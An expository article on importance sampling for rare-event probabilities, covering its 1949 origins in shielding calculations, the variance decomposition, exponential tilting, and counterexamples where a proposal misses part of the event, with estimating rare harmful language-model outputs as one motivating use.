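# Importance sampling for rare events: proposal mismatch, variance and the reliability of the estimate

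## Importance sampling, its variance and the ideal proposal (1949 to 1953)

Importance sampling is a method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. One of its main uses is to estimate the probability of a rare event, such as a neutron crossing a thick shield, a large loss on a portfolio, or a language model producing a particular harmful output. The analyst samples from a distribution under which the event happens often, then weights each sample to correct for the change of distribution. Physicists and mathematicians working on radiation shielding devised the method in the late 1940s. A good sampling distribution can reduce the number of samples needed by many orders of magnitude, but a bad one makes the weights so uneven that a few samples determine the estimate, which can then be less accurate than plain counting without any sign of the problem.

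Let the event A be a set of outcomes. The *target* p is the distribution under which the analyst wants the probability of A, μ = p(A). For instance, p could be the output distribution of a deployed language model. The *proposal* q is the distribution that supplies the samples, and its *hit rate* r = q(A) is the probability that a sample from q is in A. The *importance weight* of an outcome x is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

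### Why counting hits is not enough

The obvious way to estimate μ is *naive Monte Carlo*: draw N independent samples from the target and divide the number of hits by N. Each sample contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). For a small probability the useful measure is the error as a fraction of μ, which means dividing the variance by μ²:

relative variance = μ(1 − μ)/μ² = (1 − μ)/μ ≈ 1/μ

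Averaging over N samples divides the relative variance of a single sample by N, and the square root gives the relative error, about 1/√(μN). Since μN is the expected number of hits, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, however rare the event is. That means a million samples at μ = 10⁻⁴ and 10¹¹ at μ = 10⁻⁹.

With a smaller budget of a million samples and μ = 10⁻⁹, the estimate is exactly zero in 99.9% of runs. In nearly all the others it is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. The average over all runs is still correct, but any single run is far off. Probabilities this small can matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more than a billion people run AI agents at the same time, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run can still occur many times.

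### Origins in shielding calculations

An effective radiation shield stops nearly every particle, so a direct simulation spends nearly all its computation on particles that never get through. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces importance sampling to this problem and to two papers written a week apart in June 1949, one by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and one by Gerald Goertzel. Both belonged to a group that included John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam and Hans Bethe and studied how thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. Kahn's paper, *Stochastic (Monte Carlo) Attenuation Analysis*, was suited to engineers and physicists with only a slight knowledge of statistics. It contained the classical justification for the method, which is to multiply and divide the integrand by an arbitrary second density and then sample from that density.

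Importance sampling was called "quota sampling" early on. Kahn dropped that name because statisticians used it for something else, and in 1950 he credited Goertzel with the new one. As Andral quotes him, the idea was to sample every region with a frequency proportional to the region's importance times the probability of getting into it, where importance means how much the region contributes to the answer. The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked at the time that survey researchers in the social sciences had used versions of this idea for years, under the name "sampling with probability in proportion to size". The setting was new, though. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017) date Kahn's work of 1948 to 1952 to almost the same time as the first digital computers, and on a computer the experimenter controls the sampling completely.

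Kahn and Marshall (1953) then brought importance sampling to operations researchers in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*. They presented it as one of three general ideas for reducing the computation in simulations, along with correlated samples and statistical estimation, and cautioned that few theorems about optimal sampling schemes were known.

Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, teach the method by estimating the probability that two dice total three. Two of the 36 combinations do (one-two and two-one), so μ = 1/18, and naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of 17. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, each of these combinations has probability 1/9. The hit rate rises to 2/9, every hit gets the weight (1/36)/(1/9) = 1/4, and the relative error falls by slightly more than a factor of two. Kahn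 and Mann invite the reader to carry the bias further, to dice that show only ones and twos, so that half of all tosses total three.

The last step makes the second die depend on the first. The first die now has triple the usual chance of showing a one, and likewise a two. If it shows a one, the chance of a two on the second die rises sixfold, and if it shows a two, the chance of a one rises sixfold. Every toss now totals three and has weight 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, so the estimate is exact from the first toss.

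Kahn and Mann noted that such a perfect scheme always exists, but warned that working out the right bias takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem. They also warned that a sample biased toward one quantity is usually poor for others. For example, a design that accurately measures penetration of a shield will measure reflection from it badly. The analyst has to choose early what to concentrate on, and may well choose wrongly. Kahn and Mann offered no rule for how strongly to bias the sampling, only "a combination of judgment and calculation".

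### Why the estimate is unbiased, and when it is not

Write I(x) = 1 if x is in the event and I(x) = 0 if it is not. The importance-sampling estimate from N independent draws x₁, …, x_N of the proposal is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

Its expected value is that of a single term. The sum runs over the outcomes that q can produce, so

expected value = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x) = Σ p(x), over x in A with q(x) > 0

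The proposal's probabilities cancel, leaving the target's probability of the part of the event where q is positive. This equals μ exactly when the rest of the event has zero probability under the target. The support condition is therefore that **q must be positive at every outcome in the event where p is positive.** Outside the event, q may be zero anywhere, because those outcomes contribute nothing to the sum.

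The dice that show only ones and twos satisfy the condition for a total of three but not for a total of seven, since every way of making seven needs a face of three or more. Using them to estimate the probability of seven would give zero for any number of tosses. When a proposal covers only part of the event, the estimate converges to a plausible positive number that is too small, and more sampling only brings it closer to that number.

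The method also relies on the fact that the weight of any single outcome can be easy to compute even when the event probability is hard to compute, which Kahn and Mann called vital to appreciate. For example, a language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of a whole output is a product of known numbers. Summing these probabilities over every harmful output is infeasible, but the weight of one output is the ratio of two such products, which is routine to compute. Small discrepancies compound across tokens. If the target's probability exceeds the proposal's by 10% at each of 100 successive tokens, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

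### The variance

Because the mean of w(x)I(x) is μ, its variance is the mean of its square minus μ². The mean square is

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² = Σ p(x)²/q(x), over x in A

Dividing by μ² gives the relative variance of a single weighted sample, written V here:

V = (1/μ²) Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1, over x in A

The squared relative error of the estimate is V/N. Setting q = p recovers the naive value, 1/μ − 1.

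Since p²/q = p · w, the sum equals μW, where W is the average weight of event outcomes under the target distribution restricted to the event. Then V = W/μ − 1, so importance sampling has lower variance than naive Monte Carlo exactly when W is below 1. Because W is an average over the target but the samples come from the proposal, an outcome that is common under the target and rare under the proposal adds heavily to W yet seldom appears among the samples.

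With infinitely many outcomes, V can be infinite. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, writes that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy, but that it "can also give infinite variance". Coin tossing shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until the first head, and the event is that this takes more than 20 tosses, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Suppose also that the proposal forces 20 tails at the start in half of all runs and then continues with a fair coin. Every hit has the same weight, 2⁻¹⁹, and V = 1.

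If only the coin used after the forced tails changes, so that it lands heads three times in four, the hit rate is still one half. The estimate is still unbiased because the proposal can still produce every outcome in the event. But a run that takes j further tosses has probability 2⁻ʲ under the fair coin and 3 · 4⁻ʲ under the loaded one, so the weight doubles with each extra toss. Instead of shrinking as j grows, the terms p²/q all equal the same positive number, so their sum is infinite.

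### The ideal proposal

A lower bound on the variance shows what the best proposal looks like. Write p as (p/√q) · √q and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares:

μ² = [Σ (p/√q) · √q]² ≤ [Σ p²/q] · [Σ q] = r · Σ p²/q, all sums over x in A

Therefore Σ p²/q is at least μ²/r, and since r is at most 1, it is at least μ². The relative variance can never be negative, of course. The gain from the argument is that it identifies when V reaches zero. The first inequality becomes an equality only if p/q is constant across the event, and the second bound becomes exact only if r = 1. One distribution meets both demands, the target conditioned on the event:

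p(x|A) = p(x)/μ for x in A, and 0 elsewhere

The *ideal proposal* samples only outcomes in the event A and multiplies the target's probability of each by 1/μ, where μ is the probability of A. Every sample therefore has weight μ, so a single draw gives μ. Goertzel's notion of importance leads to the same proposal for an event, since outcomes inside A have importance 1 and all others have importance 0. Statisticians usually cite Kahn and Marshall for the general form of the result.

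The factor 1/μ depends on μ, the quantity that the analyst set out to find. Building the ideal proposal step by step, as Kahn and Mann did with the second die, still requires μ. Let g be the probability that the event will eventually occur, given what has happened so far, so that g equals μ at the start. The ideal proposal multiplies the target's probability of each next step by the ratio of g after the step to g before it. For the dice, g is 1/18 at the start and 1/6 once the first die has come up one or two, which gives the factor of three in their scheme. A winning second die raises g from 1/6 to 1, which gives the factor of six. The two factors multiply to 18, or 1/μ.

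For a language model, computing g requires summing over all possible continuations. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, and that g before the first token equals μ. The same difficulty arises in simulating neutron scatter. The thesis *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* finds that a zero-variance estimator exists but requires exact knowledge of the solution to compute, and that the variance is very sensitive to the choice of probabilities. Practical proposals are therefore approximations, often from a convenient family such as normal distributions with the mean moved toward the event.

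### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

How much an approximation costs depends on two separate faults, and the variance splits exactly along that line. The split needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, the *chi-square divergence* is

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

It equals the variance of the ratio P/Q under samples from Q. A second measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), the average log-ratio under P:

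KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x)/Q(x)]

Chi-square and KL divergence are both zero only when P and Q agree, and both depend on the order of their arguments. Chi-square is far more sensitive to a few outcomes where P/Q is huge, because it averages that ratio under P, while KL averages its logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, KL(P ‖ Q) is at most log(1 + χ²(P ‖ Q)), so a small chi-square guarantees a small KL, but not vice versa.

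Now condition both distributions on the event. Inside A, p(x) = μ · p(x|A) and q(x) = r · q(x|A). Substituting these into the formula for V gives

V = (1/r) Σ p(x|A)²/q(x|A) − 1 = [1 + χ²(p(·|A) ‖ q(·|A))]/r − 1

and rearranging gives the form in which Yang and colleagues write it:

V = (1 − r)/r + χ²(p(·|A) ‖ q(·|A))/r

They call the first term event scarcity. It depends only on the hit rate and is all that remains when the weights inside the event are equal. The second term, weight dispersion, measures how far the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of the event's outcomes. The first pair of loaded dice in Kahn and Mann's example has no dispersion, because both winning combinations have weight 1/4. Its relative variance is therefore just the scarcity term, (7/9)/(2/9) = 3.5, compared with the original 17. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √(17/3.5) ≈ 2.2, which Kahn and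 Mann describe as "slightly more than a factor of two".

If the weights within the event are equal, a hit rate of 10% gives V = 9, and 900 samples are enough for 10% accuracy whether μ is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. Raising the hit rate to 50% reduces the requirement to 100 samples, and raising it from there to 100% can remove at most one more unit of relative variance. The dispersion term has no upper limit. Once a proposal hits the event fairly often, pushing for more hits can therefore reduce the variance only a little, and may increase it greatly if the weights become more dispersed.

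### Four outcomes worked by hand

Suppose there are four outcomes a, b, c and d, with target probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.006 and 0.004. The event consists of c and d, so μ = 0.01, and given the event, c has probability 0.6 and d has probability 0.4. For any proposal q, the formula for V becomes 0.36/q(c) + 0.16/q(d) − 1. The six proposals below start with the target itself, which is naive Monte Carlo, and end with the ideal proposal.

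| Proposal | q(a) | q(b) | q(c) | q(d) | w(c) | w(d) | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.0068 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 7.30 | 7.41 |
| Very lopsided | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 0.0061 | 40 | 0.01 | 1,599 | 1,599 |
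| Near the target | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00999 | 0.00001 | 0.60 | 400 | 99 | 15,936 | 16,035 |
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The even proposal hits the event half the time and keeps the target's three-to-two ratio of c to d. Its relative variance is 0.36/0.30 + 0.16/0.20 − 1 = 1, which is 99 times smaller than that of naive Monte Carlo. The lopsided proposal hits the event 90% of the time, but its relative variance is about seven times as large as the even proposal's because almost all its hits are c. Each of its few samples of d has about 29 times the weight of a sample of c.

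The very lopsided proposal hits the event 99% of the time, and its relative variance is 16 times that of naive Monte Carlo. If an analyst draws 1,000 samples from it, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that outcome d never appears. Every hit then has the same weight, and the estimate is about 0.0060, which is 40% too low. The standard error computed from those samples is only about 0.3% of the estimate. Effective sample size, a common diagnostic, is about 990 when computed over the hits, the highest possible value for that many hits. In most of the remaining runs, d appears once. Its weight of 40 adds 0.04 to the average, which raises the estimate to about 0.046, more than four times too high. The mean over all runs is 0.01, as the proof of unbiasedness requires. Naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples has a relative error of about 31%, and the uncertainty is plain because there are only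 about ten hits.

The chi-square divergence between the ideal proposal and the very lopsided one conditioned on the event is 1,583, while the KL divergence is 3.0, or 0.5 with the arguments reversed. Of the two, only the chi-square divergence appears in the formula for the variance.

### Distance from the target is a different thing

People often describe the danger in importance sampling as a proposal that has moved too far from the target. The ideal proposal shows why that description misleads. Its chi-square divergence from the target is

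χ²(p(·|A) ‖ p) = Σ [p(x)/μ]²/p(x) − 1 = 1/μ − 1, with the sum over x in A

and its KL divergence from the target is log(1/μ). For a one-in-a-billion event the first of these is about a billion. The best possible proposal is thus enormously far from the target, and it has to be, since it puts all its probability where the target puts almost none.

The number 1/μ − 1 is also the relative variance of naive Monte Carlo, and this is no coincidence. Because the ideal proposal is zero outside the event, the general formula for V can be written as a single divergence:

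V = χ²(p(·|A) ‖ q)

For any proposal q, the relative variance of the estimate is the mismatch between q and the ideal proposal. The formula does not include the distance between q and the target p. Naive Monte Carlo uses the target as its proposal (q = p), and it does badly because the target is so far from the ideal proposal.

The proposal in the fifth row of the table does not change the probabilities of a and b, and moves only a little probability from d to c. Its divergence from the target, again measured as χ²(q ‖ p), is 0.007, against 99 for the ideal proposal, but its relative variance is 160 times that of naive Monte Carlo. It has undercoverage, meaning that it gives too little probability to a part of the event that matters under the target. That part is d, which accounts for 40% of μ.

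Yang and colleagues require the amplification, q(x)/p(x), to be roughly the same for every outcome in the event. A proposal can make the event a billion times more likely without harm if it amplifies the outcomes evenly. Their training method still penalises departure from the target, as a stand-in for uneven amplification, because departure can be measured on any sample and evenness can't be measured until the proposal produces hits. They adjust the strength of the penalty during training. If the departure fell to zero, the proposal would be the target again, with a relative variance of 1/μ − 1.

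## How far to shift the proposal (1976 to the early 1990s)

Kahn and Mann left the strength of the bias to the analyst's judgment. From 1976 onward, statisticians and engineers found problems for which they could calculate how strong it should be. They considered only proposals from a family with one adjustable number, θ, so choosing how far to shift the proposal meant choosing θ.

### Exponential tilting

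Suppose that each outcome is a number x, such as a loss or a measurement error, and that the event consists of large values of x. *Exponential tilting* (many authors write "twisting") multiplies the target's probability of each x by e^(θx) and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

q(x) = p(x) · e^(θx − Λ(θ)), where Λ(θ) is the logarithm of the mean of e^(θx) under the target

A positive θ makes large outcomes more likely, and θ = 0 leaves the target unchanged. Tilting a coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, multiplies the odds of heads by e^θ. Tilting a standard normal distribution, for which Λ(θ) = θ²/2, moves its mean from 0 to θ and leaves its variance at 1.

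The weight is w(x) = e^(−θx + Λ(θ)). If x is the sum S of n independent steps, all with the same tilt, the weights of the steps multiply to e^(−θS + nΛ(θ)). Two sequences of steps with the same sum therefore have the same weight, which removes one large source of uneven weights.

### Siegmund's sequential tests

Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, used this family to estimate how often a sequential test gives the wrong answer. Such a test examines observations one at a time, keeps a running total, and stops when the total leaves a fixed interval. The answer depends on which end the total leaves by, so the error probability is the chance of leaving by the wrong end.

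The number of steps T now varies from run to run, and the weight e^(−θS + TΛ(θ)) varies with it. Siegmund chose the positive θ for which Λ(θ) = 0, which reduces the weight to e^(−θS). When a run reaches the wrong end, S is the limit plus the amount by which the last step passed it, so all hits have nearly the same weight. Siegmund proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal as the limit moves further away, and *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits the 1976 paper with the first method of this kind for independent steps without heavy tails.

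A random walk shows how well this can work. Let the total start at 0 and move up by 1 with probability 0.4 or down by 1 with probability 0.6, and let the error be reaching +20 before −10. Siegmund's tilt swaps the two probabilities. Each step up then has weight 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and each step down has weight 3/2, so every path that ends at +20 has the same weight, (2/3)²⁰, or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The tilted walk reaches +20 before −10 in 98.3% of runs, which gives μ = 2.96 × 10⁻⁴ and a relative variance V of 0.018. An accuracy of 10% takes two runs of the tilted walk, compared with about 340,000 runs of naive Monte Carlo.

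### The link to large deviations

In many problems, the number of steps n is fixed in advance, and the goal is to find the probability that the average of n independent steps reaches some level a well above its mean. Large-deviations theory is the branch of probability that studies how fast such probabilities shrink as n grows. Its basic result is that they shrink like e^(−nI(a)), where the *rate function* I(a) is the maximum of θa − Λ(θ) over θ. The maximizing θ gives the tilted steps a mean of exactly a.

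The theory also shows that, as n grows, the distribution of the steps given that the rare event occurs approaches the tilted distribution with mean a. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) presents this result as the Gibbs conditioning principle. The tilted distribution therefore approximates the ideal proposal, and building it requires only a and Λ, which the analyst can often compute, and not μ.

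In *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*, Sadowsky (1996) recounts that Siegmund showed exactly one member of the tilted family is optimal. Bucklew, Ney and Sadowsky then showed in 1990 that the same tilt is the only optimal choice among all proposals that draw the steps independently from a common distribution. In *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, Dieker and Mandjes (2003) add that Sadowsky and Bucklew extended the method to much more general sequences of random variables in 1990, and that Lehtonen and Nyrhinen established it in 1992 for a walk that may cross a high level at any time.

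Giving the proposal the right mean is therefore not enough, and Choi and Glynn tested this by simulation. Their steps were exponential with mean 1, and the event was an average above 1.3. They compared the correct tilt, an exponential distribution with mean 1.3, with a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and variance 1. With equal numbers of samples, the normal proposal gave much smaller estimates, well below the true probability.

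### Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency

Proving optimality requires a definition of success, and researchers settled on two. Both apply to a family of problems in which μ falls toward zero, for instance because a threshold rises, with a proposal for each problem.

*Bounded relative error* means that V stays below some fixed number however small μ becomes. The coin-like walk has this property. If the upper limit moves from 20 to 200, μ falls to about 6 × 10⁻³⁶ and V is still 0.018.

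*Logarithmic efficiency*, which other authors call asymptotic efficiency or asymptotic optimality, is a weaker condition on the mean square of a single weighted sample, M = μ²(V + 1):

log M / log μ → 2 as μ → 0

The ratio can never exceed 2, because M is at least μ². For naive Monte Carlo M equals μ, so the ratio is 1.

With bounded relative error, one fixed number of samples gives 10% accuracy for every event in the family. With logarithmic efficiency, the number needed may grow without limit, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, describe the typical case, in which μ falls exponentially while V grows like a polynomial. For the average of n steps, they report that exactly one tilt is logarithmically efficient and none has bounded relative error.

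Both definitions describe a limit, so neither gives the error for a particular μ, and both ignore the computing time per sample. They also concern the true variance, but L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the analyst has to estimate it from the same samples, and that it is often harder to estimate than μ.

### A standard normal variable above 4

Let Z be a standard normal variable. The chance that Z exceeds 4 is μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about one in 31,600. This is also the chance that 16 independent standard normal steps average more than 1, so the example covers a sum as well as a single draw. Let the proposal be normal with mean θ and variance 1, which is the target after a tilt of θ. For any x,

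p(x)²/q(x) = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−x² + (x − θ)²/2) = e^(θ²) · (1/√(2π)) · e^(−(x + θ)²/2)

Apart from the factor e^(θ²), the right-hand side is the density of a normal variable with mean −θ. Its integral over x above 4 is P(Z > 4 + θ), so the general formula for the relative variance becomes

V = e^(θ²) · P(Z > 4 + θ)/μ² − 1

*Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) proves the corresponding formula for normal vectors of any dimension. The table gives its values for six shifts and splits V into event scarcity and weight dispersion.

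| Shift θ | Hit rate r | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | V | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.003% | 31,573 | 0 | 31,573 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 43.0 | 9.7 | 52.7 | 5,270 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 451 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 0.02 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 3,175 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.00003 | 11,040 | 11,040 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 99.9999999% | 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 21 billion |

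The relative variance V has a minimum of 4.47 at θ ≈ 4.12. Near the minimum, an error in θ has little effect: V is 9.3 at θ = 3 and 7.1 at θ = 5. Further away, V rises steeply on both sides. At θ = 8 only one sample in 31,600 falls outside the event, yet V is more than 2,400 times its value at θ = 4. Importance sampling becomes worse than naive Monte Carlo at about θ = 8.26, and at θ = 10 its relative variance is 6,600 times the naive one.

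The hit rate does not reflect this, since it climbs steadily down the table while event scarcity shrinks to almost nothing. The rise on the right-hand side of the U comes entirely from weight dispersion.

### Why the variance rises again

The normal density falls so fast that nearly all of the event's probability is near its edge, with about half between 4 and 4.16 and 99% between 4 and 5. A proposal with mean 8 puts only 0.13% of its samples between 4 and 5. Nearly all the rest are above 5, where the target has very little probability. A sample at 8 has weight e^(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴, while a sample at the edge has weight 1. The estimate therefore depends on the few samples that fall near the edge.

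At θ = 8, a run of 1,000 samples has a 27% chance of having none between 4 and 5. The estimate in such runs averages less than 1% of μ, although every sample is a hit. At θ = 10, three-quarters of runs of a million samples have none between 4 and 5. Naive Monte Carlo with a million samples would have about 32 hits and a relative error of 18%.

The break-even point is near θ = 8 because a proposal with mean 8 and the target with mean 0 are equally far from the edge at 4, so their densities there are equal. For larger θ, the proposal samples near the edge less often than the target does, so it undercovers the part of the event that matters most.

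An approximation shows the same pattern for any threshold t. For large x, P(Z > x) is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), and substituting this into the formula for V gives

V + 1 ≈ √(2π) · t²/(t + θ) · e^((θ − t)²/2)

At t = 4 this approximation is within about 10% of the exact value in every row of the table. The exponential factor depends only on the distance between θ and t, so a proposal that overshoots the threshold is roughly as inefficient as one that falls short by the same amount. A shift of 2t is therefore about as bad as no shift.

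At θ = t the exponential factor is 1 and V + 1 is about 1.25t. The exact V is 4.5 at t = 4, 6.9 at t = 6 (where μ is about 10⁻⁹) and 11.7 at t = 10 (where μ is about 10⁻²³). The relative variance V grows without limit, so the method does not have bounded relative error, but V grows slowly enough compared with 1/μ that the method is logarithmically efficient. If the shift is 50% too large (θ = 1.5t), V grows much faster, like e^(t²/8), which is roughly the fourth root of 1/μ.

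Too small and too large a shift can be equally inefficient, but they produce different errors. Choi and Glynn simulated sums of standard normal steps with a threshold of 0.8 per step, using several tilts and increasing numbers of samples. With too weak a tilt, or none, there were no hits at first and the estimate was zero. With too strong a tilt, hits appeared early and the estimates were positive but too low. In both cases the estimates settled only around the sample size that large-deviations theory predicted. The error from too strong a tilt is harder to notice, because a positive estimate that is far too small can be mistaken for the right answer, while an estimate of zero is clearly wrong.

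### The rule

The calculation supports centring the proposal on the most likely point of the event. For a single threshold, that point is the threshold itself. For an average of n steps, this means choosing the tilt that gives each step a mean of a. About half the samples then miss the event. In the normal example, a hit rate close to 100% is a sign that the proposal has been shifted too far.

Dieker and Mandjes give a test for whether a tilt is logarithmically efficient, which under mild conditions on the event is both necessary and sufficient. In one dimension, with rate function I, it reads

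[minimum of I(x) − θx over all x] + [minimum of I(x) + θx over the event] = 2 · [minimum of I(x) over the event]

For averages of standard normal steps, the rate function is I(x) = x²/2 and the event is x ≥ a. With a positive tilt θ, the second moment of the estimator decays at the exponential rate a² − (θ − a)²/2. Asymptotic efficiency requires a rate of a², twice the decay rate of the probability, so the only efficient tilt is θ = a.

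The rule finds the best tilt, but a tilted distribution may still have the wrong shape. When Z exceeds 4, it does so by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.80 for draws above 4 from a normal proposal with mean 4. L'Ecuyer and colleagues trace the lack of bounded relative error to this overshoot, which grows with the number of steps under a fixed tilt but stays bounded under the ideal proposal. They describe a scheme that recomputes the tilt before every step from the remaining distance and number of steps, and stops tilting as the total nears the threshold. The scheme has bounded relative error for normal steps.

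Another remedy is to change the family of proposals. McLeish (2013), in *Bounded Relative Error Importance Sampling and Rare Event Simulation*, finds that a family can reach bounded relative error if it mimics the tail of the target. For Z above 4, an exponential distribution that starts at 4 and has mean excess 1/4 is a close match. Its relative variance is 0.010, so one sample gives an accuracy of about 10%. The best-known normal shift needs 451 samples for the same accuracy.

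### What the rule assumes

Tilting requires the mean of e^(θx) under the target to be finite. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as the lognormal, this mean is infinite for every positive θ, so no tilted version exists. For a heavy-tailed walk, L'Ecuyer and colleagues instead approximate g, the probability that the event will eventually occur given the path so far, and prove that the resulting estimator has bounded relative error.

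The analyst must also know the target well enough to sample from its tilted version. An analyst who has only samples from the target can instead reweight them to approximate the tilted distribution. Juneja and Gupta, in *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of exponentially tilted distributions*, find that this is fundamentally hard for unbounded distributions, while for bounded ones a large tilt needs far fewer samples.

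A further assumption is that the problem has few dimensions. Bai and colleagues consider the probability that d independent normal coordinates all exceed the same threshold. The most likely point of this event is its corner, and a proposal centred there lands in the event with probability only 2⁻ᵈ. V + 1 is the one-dimensional value raised to the power d. With a threshold of 4 and ten coordinates, it is 5.51¹⁰, or about 26 million. The proposal still counts as logarithmically efficient, because the definition holds d fixed while the threshold rises, but 10% accuracy would take 2.6 billion samples. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that classical tilts are difficult to construct for a language model's long token sequences, because they depend on strong modelling assumptions and low-dimensional structure.

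Finally, the whole event has to lie beyond a flat boundary that passes through its most likely point, perpendicular to the direction of the tilt. Sadowsky calls such a point a dominating point and shows that without one, a single tilt cannot control all the higher moments of the estimate and may not control even its variance. An event in several pieces can easily fail this condition, because tilting toward the most likely piece may make the others even rarer than they were under the target.

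## Proposals that miss part of the event (1995 to 2000)

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, built problems in which the single tilt that large-deviations theory recommends is provably worse than naive Monte Carlo. In each problem the event can happen in more than one way, and the tilt neglects the less likely ways. In some of the problems, the variance under the tilt falls more slowly than the naive variance as the event becomes rarer. In others it rises, and it can even be infinite. Dieker and Mandjes describe the examples as variations on two standard problems, one in which a walk crosses a level and one in which the average of n steps reaches a level.

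### A tilt toward the likeliest piece

Suppose the n steps are independent standard normal variables, and the event is that their average is above a or below −b, where b is larger than a. The low side is less likely than the high side, and its share of μ shrinks exponentially as n grows. The leading large-deviations term therefore depends only on a, and the recommended tilt gives every step a mean of a.

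A run whose steps add up to S then has weight e^(−aS + na²/2). On the high side S is at least na, so no weight exceeds e^(−na²/2). On the low side S is at most −nb, so every weight is at least e^(nab + na²/2), an enormous number. The two sides contribute separately to the mean square of a single weighted sample:

high side: e^(na²) · P(Z > 2a√n), which shrinks like e^(−na²)

low side: e^(na²) · P(Z > (b − a)√n), which behaves like e^(na² − n(b − a)²/2)

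For naive Monte Carlo the mean square is μ, which shrinks like e^(−na²/2). Comparing the exponents shows how the result depends on b.

| Position of the lower limit | Mean square under the recommended tilt as n grows |
|---|---|
| b between a and 2.41a | Grows |
| b between 2.41a and 2.73a | Shrinks more slowly than for naive Monte Carlo |
| b between 2.73a and 3a | Shrinks faster than for naive Monte Carlo, but the tilt is not logarithmically efficient |
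| b of 3a or more | Shrinks fast enough for logarithmic efficiency |

With a = 1, b = 2 and n = 16, the high side has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the low side 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The variance of a single weighted sample is 281, compared with 0.00003 for a naive sample. At n = 25 the event is about a hundred times rarer, and the variance under the tilt rises to about 20,600.

The variance can be infinite only if the target has a heavier low tail. If the target's density falls like e^(−|x|) as x goes to minus infinity, the weight grows like e^(θ|x|), where θ is the tilt. When θ is 1 or more, the product of density and weight never shrinks, so its integral over the low side is infinite.

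### Half the right answer

The low side in that example contributes almost nothing to μ. The error is much more serious when the neglected piece is as likely as the other one. Let the event be that a standard normal variable Z lies above 4 or below −4, so that μ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 15,800. Let the proposal be normal with mean 4 and variance 1, which gave V = 4.5 when the event was only the upper tail. With both tails in the event,

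V = e^16 · [P(Z > 8) + P(Z < 0)]/μ² − 1 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

The term P(Z < 0) is one half and comes from the lower tail. A sample below −4 is more than eight standard deviations below the proposal's mean, which has probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The probability that a run of 1,000 samples contains at least one is therefore about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

In practically every run, about half the samples are above 4, all their weights are below 0.00034, and the estimate is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of the upper tail alone. Its relative standard error is about 7%, so the true value is about 15 standard errors from the estimate. A million samples would reduce the relative standard error to 0.2%, but the estimate would still be half of μ.

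The estimator is still unbiased, even though its estimate is too low in almost every run. A sample at −4 has weight e^24, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, so a single one in a run of 1,000 would raise the estimate of this probability to about 26 million. The chance that a run includes a sample at or below −4 is about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the average estimate in such runs is about 5 × 10⁷. The product of these two numbers is the missing 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

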